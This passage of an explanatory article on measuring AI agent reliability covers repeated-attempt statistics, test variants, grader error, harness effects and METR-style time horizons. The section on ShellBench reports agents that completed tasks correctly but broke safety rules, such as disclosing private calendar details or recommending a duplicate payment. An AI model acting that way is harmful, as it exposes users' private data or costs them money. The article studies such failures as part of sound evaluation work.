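| Claimed success rate | Clean attempts on one task | The same for all 507 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 14,703 |
| 95% | 59 | 29,913 |
| 99% | 299 | 151,593 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 1,518,465 |

A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the failure rate the company will accept. Li and colleagues ran 10,140 attempts per model, which is already a lot for a benchmark. Showing 99% reliability on every task would take about 15 times as many.

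If one of the 299 attempts fails, the company can't replace it with another. To support the same claim, it would need 473 attempts with no more than one failure, or 628 with no more than two. It should choose one of these plans before it starts, because a team that starts over after every failed batch will eventually get the result it wants. For example, an agent with an 86% success rate completes a batch of 20 without a failure about once in every 20 batches.

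Testing many tasks creates a similar problem. If an agent had an 86% success rate on each of the 507 tasks, it would still get a perfect record on about 25 of them by luck. Some of Kimi-K3's 68 perfect records are probably due to luck too. A company that uses one batch of attempts to choose which tasks to automate should confirm the choice with a fresh batch.

Claims of very high reliability also require a very accurate check. If the check wrongly rejects 1% of correct results, even a perfect agent has only a 5% chance of completing 299 attempts without a recorded failure. False accepts are more dangerous because they hide failures. If the check always accepts a booking that lacks its change fee, 2,995 attempts without a recorded failure provide no evidence of how often the agent forgets the fee.

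### More attempts or more tasks

A company with a fixed budget has to choose between running the same tasks more often and adding new ones. Milletarì and Kundu, who also worked on Thinkingbox-Bench, distinguish variation within a task, where an agent may pass one attempt and fail the next, from variation between tasks, where some are harder for the agent than others.

Let M be the number of tasks, N the number of attempts at each, and ρ the agent's true success rate on a task. If the tasks are a random sample of the work the company cares about, the variance of the measured average is

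variance = (τ² + q / N) / M

Here τ² is the variance of ρ between tasks, and q is the average of ρ(1 − ρ), which measures the variation within a task. The standard error is the square root of this variance. More attempts reduce only the q / N part, while more tasks reduce both parts.

In an example by Milletarì and Kundu, a simulated agent attempts 20 tasks 20 times each, and each task's success rate is drawn uniformly from 0% to 100%. The agent passes 48.3% of the attempts. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks gives a standard error of 2.5 points. The correct figure is 7.3 points, almost three times as large, because the attempts cover only 20 tasks.

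The formula shows what else it could do with 400 attempts if success rates are spread in the same way. These are expected values, so the first row differs a little from the simulated result:

| Tasks | Attempts at each | Expected standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 6.8 points |
| 40 | 10 | 5.0 points |
| 100 | 4 | 3.5 points |
| 400 | 1 | 2.5 points |

One attempt at each of 400 tasks gives the most precise average, but it can't show whether the AI passes any task consistently. A sensible plan is to estimate the average from a few attempts at each of many tasks, then run many more attempts on the tasks the company wants to automate.

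The same choice affects what the company can conclude when every attempt passes. If the agent passes one attempt at each of 299 requests drawn at random from its future work, the company can claim an average success rate of at least 99%. But the agent could still fail every time on a rare kind of request that makes up 1% of the work. Passing one booking task 299 times supports the 99% claim for that task but provides little evidence about the others.

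The published standard errors allow a rough split of the variation in Astra's and Kimi-K3's results. About 15% of Astra's variation is between attempts at the same task and 85% is between tasks. For Kimi-K3, a little over half is between attempts at the same task. Astra's outcome therefore depends mostly on which task it gets, which matches the counts.

Astra is probably slightly better than the other model on these 507 tasks, where it leads by 0.9 points in pass@1. The only uncertainty in that comparison comes from repeated attempts, and the standard error of the lead is about 0.4 points. For similar tasks in general, the standard error is about 2.6 points if the two averages are treated as independent, so the lead is almost no evidence that Astra is better. Both models attempted the same tasks, so comparing them task by task would probably make this estimate more precise. More attempts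 can't make the set representative, though, and Li and colleagues don't claim that their tasks are a random sample of business work.

The distinction also matters for coding agents. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) tested them three times on each of 284 tasks, which involved answering questions about a codebase, writing tests, or reorganising code without changing what it does. GPT-5.4, in OpenAI's coding harness Codex, had a pass@1 of 43.5% and passed all three attempts on 29.2% of tasks. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code, the figures were 31.6% and 14.4%.

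The researchers give a 95% interval of plus or minus 3.3 points for GPT-5.4's average, but they calculate it as if every attempt were a separate task. Their own pass^3 figure implies an interval of roughly plus or minus 5 points if the result is meant to apply to similar tasks beyond those tested. Some of the measured inconsistency may also come from the grading. Language models judge each answer against a list of requirements, all of which it must meet, and questions about a codebase have 10.5 requirements on average. Raghavendra and colleagues validated the judge, but even a judge with a 1% error rate on each requirement would wrongly fail about 10% of correct answers.

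Their results also suggest that a better average doesn't always bring better consistency. With a minimal harness that offers only a command line, GPT-5.4 had a pass@1 of 38.0% and a pass^3 of 28.9%. Moving to Codex raised pass@1 by 5.5 points but pass^3 by only 0.3, so almost all the extra passes came on tasks that the agent still failed at least once. This evidence is tentative because the agent attempted each task only three times.

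### What an average hides after training

Comparing results task by task can also show what training changed. Milletarì and Kundu did this for Qwen3.8-27B before and after training on business tasks. The share of tasks the model passed at least once did not differ significantly over five attempts (pass@5) and was almost identical over 20 (pass@20). The trained model did better at passing on every attempt (pass^5 and pass^20), so training mainly made it more consistent on tasks it could already do.

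But the improvement was uneven. The observed success rate rose on 291 tasks, fell on 126 and stayed the same on 90. Many of these changes are noise, since an unchanged agent rarely gets exactly the same score twice. The 95% interval for the change excluded zero on 164 tasks, including both gains and losses, whereas chance alone would produce about 25.

The 9.3-point gain on the hotel tasks has a standard error of 1.1 points. The randomness of repeated attempts alone would produce an error of about that size, so it reflects uncertainty about the gain on these 104 tasks but not on other hotel requests. The success rate still fell on 24 of the tasks. A hotel should check which tasks got worse before replacing its old agent, because they may include a common request that the old agent handled reliably.

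### Why the same agent passes and then fails

Repeated attempts show that an agent is inconsistent, but not why. Li and colleagues sorted failed attempts by what had visibly gone wrong. On average, 80% of a model's failures involved a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful search that the agent didn't recover from. For Astra, the figure was 97%.

In one example, a bank employee with read-only access to an internal system asked for permission to make changes. The agent tried to grant it, and the tool returned an error because he already had access. The bank's policy was to handle the upgrade as a new access request, but the agent didn't recover from the error. Astra averaged about two tool errors per attempt, so whether an attempt passes may often depend on what the agent does after an error. These labels don't prove the cause, however, because an attempt with several problems gets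 only one label, and a fixed order of rules puts tool problems first.

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested agents on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary software such as web browsers and office programs. An agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% all ten times. The researchers tested three possible causes of this inconsistency, varying one at a time: randomness, unclear instructions and changing plans.

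One experiment removed randomness from three smaller models by making them always choose the most likely next word and controlling for small calculation differences on the server. Pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for one model and from 15.2% to 20.5% for another, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for the third. All three models still passed some tasks on one attempt and failed them on another, probably because small differences in the computer environment changed what they did next. Removing randomness can also make an agent repeat the same mistake every time.

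Clearer instructions helped more. The researchers used each task's checking program to rewrite the instructions so that they stated what counted as success. They then had each agent attempt the clarified tasks several times, drew up a plan from what had worked and failed, and gave it to the agent for the next attempts. A further round of attempts produced a revised plan. The table shows pass^3:

| | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
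|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Clarified instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Clarified instructions and a plan | 61.8% | 63.2% | 43.5% |
| Clarified instructions and a revised plan | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

For GPT-5, clarifying the instructions raised pass^3 by 12 points, and the plans added another 7.5, but the plans made Claude slightly less reliable. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suggest that Claude often solved tasks by writing code, and that the system that compared the attempts had trouble detecting the code's effects.

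Part of the gain from clarification may be due to how the benchmark checks results. If an instruction allows two reasonable results and the check accepts only one, an agent that varies between them will look unreliable even when a user would accept either. Making the plans also required knowing which earlier attempts had succeeded. A hotel usually doesn't know this for live bookings, but it could make plans from test bookings instead.

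These results suggest starting with the booking agent's instructions. If the policy doesn't say whether a ticket should stay open while a hotel confirms a change, the agent may close it on some attempts and leave it open on others. Customers will still leave out details, so the agent also needs to ask for them consistently. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found that explaining what was wrong after a failed attempt helped more than only reporting the failure. When allowed up to five retries, Kimi reached a pass^3 of 63.4% with explanations and 49.6% without them.

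Three attempts per task are too few to show which tasks an agent solves reliably. An agent that succeeds at a task 70% of the time will pass three times in a row about a third of the time. The researchers therefore compared how many tasks became consistently solved after clarification with how many stopped being consistently solved. For GPT-5, the first number was larger by 48, far more than chance would explain.

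On the same tasks, Claude's pass^3 was 61.2% when all three attempts ran in an unchanged desktop and 55.7% when two of them ran in desktops that differed only in appearance.

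## Testing with changed wording, software and conditions

Claude's pass^3 fell by 5.5 points on those desktop tasks when only the software's appearance changed. Repeating one fixed test can't reveal a weakness like this, because it measures only how much the agent varies on that test. For example, a booking agent might pass all 20 runs when a guest writes "Please move my stay from 3 May to 5 May", but fail every time a guest writes "I'm arriving on the 5th now, not the 3rd".

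To find such failures, a company needs variants, which are versions of a test task that change something the agent should handle. It should record each variant's results separately, because an average over ten wordings can hide one that always fails.

### Building variants with known answers

Every variant of a faulty task inherits the fault, so the company should check the original first. *Large Language Model Benchmarks Do Not Test Reliability* reports that errors in benchmark answer keys are common enough to hide real failures, and proposes carefully cleaned "platinum" benchmarks. An earlier review had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in *τ-bench*, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous requests, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. On those tasks the agents scored higher, and their stated confidence matched their results better. An agent that is sure of a correct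 booking change looks overconfident if the answer key marks the change wrong.

Once the original is sound, the company can change one feature at a time:

| What changes | Example | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Move my stay" becomes "I'm arriving on the 5th now" | Same as before |
| Names and dates | Ms Rossi in Lisbon becomes Mr Okafor in Leeds | The same change, made to the new record |
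| Order | The right reservation comes third in the search results, not first | Same as before |
| Tool format | "2026-05-03" becomes "3 May 2026" | Same as before |
| Tool fault | The first call to the booking tool times out | Same as before, with the change made only once |
| A fact that matters | The request arrives after the deadline for changes | A refusal, as the policy requires |

When names, dates or prices change, one program should write the request, the starting records and the correct final records from a single template. Otherwise, if someone changes a date in the request but not in the answer key, the mismatch will look like the agent's mistake. Running a known correct solution through every variant catches these errors. Rabanser and colleagues recommend generating test tasks from adjustable settings instead of keeping a fixed list, which also makes it harder for an agent to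 look up the answers online.

A request that misses the deadline is a new task, because its right answer is different. It still belongs in the set, since it can expose an agent that approves any request that looks familiar.

Rewording is harder to automate because a small change can alter the meaning. For example, a guest who wants to "pause" a membership may not want to cancel it. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task. In *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, a smaller model was told to write up to ten versions of each question while keeping the meaning and the expected answer the same. It produced no acceptable version for 14 of the 236 questions, so the researchers left those out of their comparison. A company can check its paraphrases by asking someone who hasn't seen the original to read each one and write down the right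 result. If that result differs from the answer key, the company should discard the paraphrase.

To test tool faults, Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail with a probability of 20%, using connection, login and tool-call errors. A typical hotel task in Thinkingbox-Bench takes 8.8 actions, so if each call fails independently at that rate, about 86% of attempts would meet at least one fault. The correct final state stays the same as long as the tool works on a later try. If the tool stays down, the agent should leave no half-finished change and pass the case to a person.

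One useful test for a refund agent has the tool send the money and then time out before confirming it. A careful agent looks up the order before trying again, because simply retrying would pay the customer twice.

The company should also rerun the original alongside each variant, because results vary even when nothing changes. If an agent passes 70% of the time on both, a batch of 20 attempts on each will differ by four or more passes in over a fifth of comparisons. A gap of that size is a reason to run more attempts before rewriting the agent's instructions.

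### Easy questions in families of four

Google DeepMind built a benchmark of easy questions around this idea. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 text and image prompts covering 20 basic skills, such as counting objects, simple arithmetic and following formatting rules. One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The prompts form 136 families of four. In *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, Faisal (2026) describes each family as a seed question and three variations in wording, objects or layout. Changing the objects can change the answer, so a family may include closely related tasks as well as rewordings of the same task.

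Kelly and colleagues score each family in two ways. Family pass@4 gives credit if the model succeeds at least once. Family pass^4 requires consistent success across both repeated runs and the family's variants, which seems to mean four correct runs of each of the four prompts, or 16 correct answers. The top five models score as follows:

| Measure | Top five models |
|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 96% to 98% |
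| Family pass@4 | 100% |
| Family pass^4 | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

One of the top five models scored 80.5% on the strict measure, so the measure must count repeated runs. If one right answer to each of the four prompts were enough, a model that failed 4% of single attempts would fail at most 16% of the families and score at least 84%, or 82% allowing for rounding.

They also show that the best model's mistakes are concentrated. A model that answered 98% of prompts correctly and made its mistakes at random would get 16 right answers in a row only 72% of the time. The best model consistently passed 92.4% of families, so most of its mistakes must fall in a small number of them. Faisal identifies this model as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and writes that it fails nearly 8% of the time, but that figure is the share of families it doesn't pass consistently. It gets only about 2% to 4% of individual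 answers wrong.

Visual perception accounts for 73% of all wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helps much less with perception than with text and symbolic tasks. A shop that asks customers for photos of damaged goods should therefore test variants of the photos too, and shouldn't expect a higher reasoning setting to fix the failures.

The scores probably understate how well models handle easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts and reviewers agreed that a failure would look absurd. This selection is a good way to find weaknesses, but it makes the exam harder than a random sample of easy questions.

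The same filter makes progress hard to interpret. According to Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, leading models improved significantly on the exam over the six months before its release in November 2026. Some improvement would be likely even without better models, because a model that failed a question once in four attempts may well pass it next time. The exam also leaves out tools and long conversations, so it covers only part of what a booking agent does.

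### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues applied changes like these to agents that do use tools, and combined the results with repeated runs. Their twelve metrics fall under the four properties introduced earlier:

| Property | What they measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and use similar resources |
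| Robustness | How much of the success rate survives tool faults, changed data and tool formats, and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it separates successes from failures, and a score that combines the two |
| Safety | How often the agent follows the rules, and how serious the violations are when it doesn't |

The two metrics for actions can give very different results. Suppose the booking agent finds the reservation, checks for a room, reads the policy and makes the change in one attempt, but reads the policy before checking for a room in another. It took the same four actions both times, so it scores 1 for using the same kinds of action. To score order, the researchers count the insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other, divide by the length of the longer sequence, and subtract the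 result from 1. Here, two of the four actions must be replaced, so the score is 1 − 2/4, or 0.5.

Good calibration alone doesn't tell staff which cases to review. Suppose an agent makes 100 booking changes, gets 80 right, and reports 80% confidence every time. Its calibration score is 1 because its confidence matches its success rate exactly, but that confidence doesn't help staff find the 20 mistakes. Another agent also gets 80 right, but reports 95% confidence on each success and 20% on each failure. Its calibration score is lower, at 0.92, but staff can catch every mistake by checking the low-confidence cases.

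The combined measure, the Brier score, ranks the two agents in the more useful order. It is 1 minus the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the result (1 for a success, 0 for a failure) across tasks. The agent that always states 80% confidence scores 0.84, and the other scores 0.99.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with the Brier score standing for predictability.

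### Reliability against accuracy over time

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 26 clean airline tasks from *τ-bench* and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require browsing the web, using files and reasoning through several steps. Each agent attempted each task five times. Where a model had a randomness setting, the researchers set it to zero.

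Accuracy rose substantially over those two years, but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability rose moderately on *τ-bench* and hardly at all on GAIA. Newer models were better calibrated and broke fewer rules, but their outcomes still varied from one attempt to the next. Agents were more consistent in which actions they took than in the order they took them. The most common rule violation on *τ-bench* was getting an amount of money wrong, such as a charge or refund.

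Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists results on two benchmarks. On one, the model's accuracy was 62.8%. It scored 0.95 for robustness and 0.80 for predictability but only 0.61 for consistency, for an overall score of 0.79. On the other, its accuracy was 79.5% and its overall score was 0.89.

In the robustness tests, most models kept nearly all of their success rate when tools failed or formats changed, but rewording the instructions hurt some models much more than others. In Thinkingbox-Bench, however, most failures involved an unrecovered tool problem, such as an error or a failed search. The results probably differ because the tool problems were different. Retrying often gets an agent past a random timeout, but it doesn't help when the tool reports that an employee already has the access he asked for. Tests with injected faults should therefore include errors that force the agent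 to change its plan.

The robustness score can also miss failures because it compares average success rates. If rewording makes an agent fail ten tasks it used to pass and pass ten it used to fail, the agent still gets a perfect score of 1. A company should calculate the ratio and also count the tasks on which the agent did worse.

The flat trend also calls for caution. Rabanser and colleagues designed the metrics to be independent of accuracy, but the formulas don't fully separate the two. A model that always fails a task gets a high consistency score, so a new model that turns near-certain failures into occasional successes will score lower, even though every change is an improvement. This could account for part of the weak trend on GAIA and help explain why smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models may also score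 lower because they can solve a task in more ways.

The Brier score moves in the other direction. An agent that always states its exact average success rate scores 0.75 if it succeeds half the time and 0.95 if it succeeds 95% of the time, even though it has learned nothing about which tasks it will fail.

Using only five attempts per task also distorts the results. An agent with a true success rate of 50% should score 0 for outcome consistency, but it scores 0.2 on average because five attempts can't split evenly between success and failure, and sometimes split very unevenly. The published version of the paper credits several readers with finding a mistake in how an earlier version calculated this metric.

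Rabanser and colleagues also note that they used only one harness for each benchmark and relied on a language model to judge safety. They add that setting randomness to zero may make agents look more reliable than they are at the settings that give the best accuracy. The study predates models such as GPT-6 Astra.

The opposite pattern appeared on tasks that required finding the root cause of a fault. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested two models on such cases, three times each. The stronger model, Sol, solved only 2 to 7 percentage points more of the cases at least once than the weaker model, Luna. But the share of cases solved on some attempts and not others fell from 32–36% with Luna to 7–8% with Sol, so the stronger model was mainly more consistent.

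The two studies used different tasks, models and measures, so they don't directly contradict each other. Together they suggest that a better model is sometimes much more consistent, but that a company can't assume it will be.

### One hundred everyday tasks in five harnesses

A company may also change the software around the model. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters on 100 everyday tasks based on more than 10 million requests to personal AI assistants. Each task gives the agent a set of files (the median is 188), some of which are outdated or contradict each other. In one task, the agent has to choose a restaurant for four friends. A saved web page lists one restaurant as open, but a newer email says it is closed that evening for a private event.

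The researchers ran 12 models in five harnesses, at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each combination. They excluded one pairing of model and harness because it would have required modifying the harness, so the total was 53,100 attempts. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average, passing 62.5% of single attempts. It passed at least once in three attempts on 75.1% of tasks and all three times on 48.8%. Across all combinations of model and harness, these figures were 44.4%, 61.2% and 28.2%.

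On average, the harness made little difference. Mean pass rates ranged from 42.9% to 45.2% across harnesses. The choice of model accounted for 95.7% of the variation in scores and the harness for 0.36%. These shares partly reflect the mix of weak and strong models in the study. Among the five best models, the choice of model accounted for 65.6% of the variation and the harness for 16.5%.

For a company that has already chosen a model, the averages hide the most important differences. The results for Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 are an example:

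| Harness | Astra, pass@1 | Astra, pass^3 | Fable 5.2, pass@1 | Fable 5.2, pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 64.7% | 54.7% | 60.0% | 44.0% |
| Pi | 65.3% | 52.7% | 61.0% | 48.3% |
| Hermes | 64.7% | 51.3% | 65.3% | 53.0% |
| OpenClaw | 62.4% | 47.7% | 60.0% | 45.0% |
| Claude Code | 55.4% | 37.7% | 63.0% | 44.7% |

When Astra moves from Codex to Claude Code, its pass@1 falls by 9 points and its pass^3 by 17. Fable 5.2 does better in Claude Code than in Codex on single attempts, but about equally well on three in a row. With only 100 tasks, differences of a few points may be due to chance. Even so, a company that switches harness should rerun its repeated-attempt tests, because a small change in the average can come with a much larger change in consistency.

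An agent can also score lower in a particular harness because it fails to deliver any files. Muse Wonder Full, a model from Meta, passed 56.0% of attempts in Pi but 38.1% in Claude Code, where 18.9% of its runs left no files. Some of that drop may therefore come from a compatibility problem that a developer could fix. Koc and colleagues changed each harness's instructions, tools and other software together, so their results can't show which of these caused a difference.

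Reasoning effort is another setting that should be tested separately. Eleven of the 12 models did better at their highest level than at their lowest, but Google's Gemini 4 Carbon did 4.1 points worse on average. In Pi, its pass rate fell from 61.3% to 46.0%.

### Right results that broke a safety rule

ShellBench grades most tasks with a list of requirements, and an attempt passes only if it meets all of them. Some requirements are about whether the work is correct, and others are about whether the agent avoided a harmful or forbidden step. In one task, the agent may use a private calendar entry to choose a clinic appointment, but it must not mention the entry in its reply to the clinic.

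Of the 26,151 attempts that met every requirement for correct work, 2,589 (9.9%) broke at least one safety requirement. For Astra, the share was 6.5%. A company that checked only the finished work would have accepted all 2,589. The booking agent would fail in the same way if it moved a reservation correctly but included another guest's details in the confirmation message.

The 9.9% probably overstates unsafe behaviour somewhat. In the tasks intended for public release, six of the ten safety requirements that agents failed most often also count not mentioning the issue as a failure. For example, one task required answers to make sure someone could collect a child from school, and 79.5% of answers failed that requirement, including any that didn't mention the child. Leaving out the pickup is a serious omission, but it is a different kind of mistake from recommending a duplicate payment. The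 automatic judge was also too strict on safety in a small sample. Human reviewers agreed with only 10 of the 17 safety failures it reported, compared with 81 of the 84 passes.

All-or-nothing grading affects the main scores too. In the restaurant task, agents picked the right place in 522 of 531 attempts, but only 152 attempts passed. Another 331 failed only because they didn't name all the files behind the choice, as the user had asked. When the researchers removed the requirements about naming sources and avoiding outdated information, Astra's average rose from 62.5% to 74.7%. In the harness ranking, Codex rose from fourth to first, and OpenClaw, which six of the study's authors maintain, fell from first to fourth. OpenClaw's lead under the original rules was only 0.01 points.

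### When the judge is inconsistent

The language model GPT-6.1 Sol judged 90 of the 100 tasks. It was also one of the 12 models in the comparison, which could bias the results if it favours work like its own. Koc and colleagues compared its verdicts on 278 individual requirements with those of human reviewers, who didn't see the model's. The two agreed 89.9% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.75.

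A task has a median of 7.5 requirements, so errors in judging single requirements add up, as in *SWE Atlas*. Reviewers disagreed with 12 of the 198 passes in the sample and 16 of the 80 failures. Any one of those 16 could have made an otherwise successful attempt fail. The sample deliberately balanced different kinds of verdict, so these shares don't give the judge's error rate over the whole benchmark. No people graded complete attempts.

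In a separate check, the judge graded the same 40 pieces of work several times, and six of them received both a pass and a fail. Inconsistent grading affects pass^3 because three equally good attempts can receive different verdicts. This may explain some of the tasks that Astra passed only once or twice in three attempts. A company can distinguish inconsistent grading from inconsistent work by saving the agent's work and grading each result several times. If the verdict on the same result changes, the judge needs fixing first.

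## How errors add up in long tasks

Hotel tasks in Thinkingbox-Bench take 8.8 actions on average, but a company may want to give an AI much longer jobs, and each extra action is another chance to make a mistake. Moving a conference party to new dates, for example, could mean finding 60 reservations, checking room availability and recalculating every bill.

### When every step has to succeed

Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the agent completes the task with probability p^n. At 99% per step, 70 steps bring the success rate down to about 50%. Turning the formula round gives the number of steps an agent can take at an overall success rate s, which is ln(s) / ln(p):

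| Success per step | Steps at 50% overall | Steps at 90% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

To finish a 100-step task 90% of the time, an agent must get each step right about 99.9% of the time. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks like a tiny gain on a test of single steps, but it lets the agent complete tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate.

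Errors add up when an agent repeats a short task, just as they do in one long task. Twenty hotel tasks take 176 actions in total, so an agent that gets 99% of actions right would pass one task about 92% of the time but 20 in a row only 17% of the time.

Real agents depart from this model in several ways, most importantly because they can notice and repair mistakes. In the tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra averaged about two tool errors per attempt. If those errors fell at random and every one were fatal, only about 14% of attempts would pass, but Astra passed 58%. If an agent makes an error on a share e of steps and repairs a share r of those errors, its effective success rate per step is 1 − e(1 − r). An agent that makes errors on 1% of steps and repairs 90% of them therefore has an effective success rate of 99.9% per step. Voting on each step can also raise this rate.

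Steps also differ in importance. Suppose an agent changes a booking by making eight lookups, each of which succeeds 99.9% of the time, and one change to the database, which succeeds 90% of the time. The agent completes 89% of these tasks, and perfecting all eight lookups would raise that to only 90%.

Finally, one error can cause others. An agent that opens the wrong guest's reservation at the second step will go on to check the wrong dates and the wrong fee. The mistake also stays in the text the model continues from, which may make further mistakes more likely. The success rate per step then falls as the task goes on, and p^n overestimates the chance of completing the whole task correctly.

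### How METR reads a time horizon

Steps are hard to count in open-ended work, because one agent may write a short program where another edits 60 records by hand. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, therefore measured length by the time a human expert needs. METR still uses their method. For each model it fits a single curve to the results on all its tasks:

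success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model succeeds with probability p on tasks of length h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β), so the 80% horizon is h · (1/4)^(1/β). METR takes both horizons from the same curve instead of looking for a separate group of tasks that the model passes 80% of the time. A few failures on two-minute tasks can move the 50% horizon by hours.

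A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks, but its chance of success can vary widely from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third on every attempt, failed another third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of passing each task, six attempts would all give the same result on only about 3% of them.

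### Ord's constant failure rate

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed a simpler curve. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human time. This is p^n with minutes in place of steps, and it gives every agent a half-life:

success rate = 2^(−t / h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent that completes half of all one-day jobs would complete a quarter of two-day jobs. The 80% horizon is always ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or 0.322, times the 50% horizon.

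When Ord wrote, the best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizons of 59 and 15 minutes give a ratio of 0.25. He considered this close enough to the predicted ratio, given the noise in the data. His curve fitted about as well overall as METR's, even though it has one adjustable number per model and METR's has two. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents of the time were bad at recovering from mistakes.

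People's success rate fell more slowly than it would with a constant failure rate. It was about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half and still above 20% at 12 hours, where a constant failure rate would leave 0.4%. (Ord gives 6.25%, but that figure halves the success rate each time the task length doubles, whereas his model squares it.) Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that combining results from people of different ability makes the curve look flatter.

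Claude Opus 4.5 fits the proposal much less well. METR's first estimates, which The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports, were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. The ratio is 0.09, less than a third of what a constant rate predicts. Extending both curves from the same 50% horizon shows how much the choice matters:

| Success rate | Task length, constant failure rate | Task length, METR's curve |
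|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 93 min | 27 min |
| 90% | 44 min | 7 min |
| 99% | 4 min | 7 seconds |

The seven-second figure is only a rough estimate. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

### What could explain the gap

Part of the gap comes from a mistake in METR's statistics. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) explains that the mistake made all its curves slightly too flat, which raised the 50% horizon and lowered the 80% horizon for strong models. The Opus 4.5 estimates predate the correction, which reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

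Failures on very easy tasks have a larger effect. The note examines Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% and 80% horizons were about 12 hours and 70 minutes, a ratio of 0.10. METR changed all the model's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes and fitted the curve again. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell to nine hours, even though the altered results were strictly better. This happens because a steep curve predicts almost certain success on the shortest tasks. If a model passes only 90% of tasks where the curve predicts 99.9%, the fit has to become flatter, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

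Without those failures, the ratio for Opus 4.6 rises above 0.2, so much of its low ratio comes from mistakes on easy tasks, which p^n doesn't explain. These mistakes still matter to a hotel, because most of its requests are short.

Errors in the human times also flatten the curve by mixing easier and harder tasks at the same recorded length. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. Most of the recorded times are guesses for tasks near the limit of what frontier models can do. METR (2026) notes in its January description of the enlarged task suite that people had timed only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. A rough correction for this noise gives Opus 4.6 horizons of 7 hours 38 minutes and 1 hour 16 minutes, a ratio of 0.17, though METR is very unsure of the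 size of the correction.

The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for a model. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes falls in that flat range, so a small change in the success rate can shift the horizon a lot. Its 50% horizon is also uncertain. The 95% interval was 110 to 1,268 minutes on the original tasks, and METR later measured 320 minutes on the enlarged suite, with an interval of 170 to 729.

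In February 2026, Ord gave up the constant failure rate and concluded that an agent's risk of failure per minute declines during a task. Hamilton (2026), in *Peto's paradox and the future of AI agents*, had fitted a Weibull curve, exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the time scale and k sets how the failure rate changes. The rate is constant if k is 1, falls during the task if k is smaller, and rises if k is larger. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports that k was below 1 for every AI model, at around 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people.

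A k of 0.6 would put the 80% horizon at 0.15 of the 50% horizon, which is closer to Opus 4.5's 0.09 but still too high. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have a lower k, closer to that of humans, which would have explained the gap. Its estimated k was instead similar to that of other agents. Ord says he is "pretty puzzled", and his best guess is that the gap is noise. He also notes that the Weibull curve predicts a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's curve does, and that the data can't show which is right.

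### Easy and hard tasks in one curve

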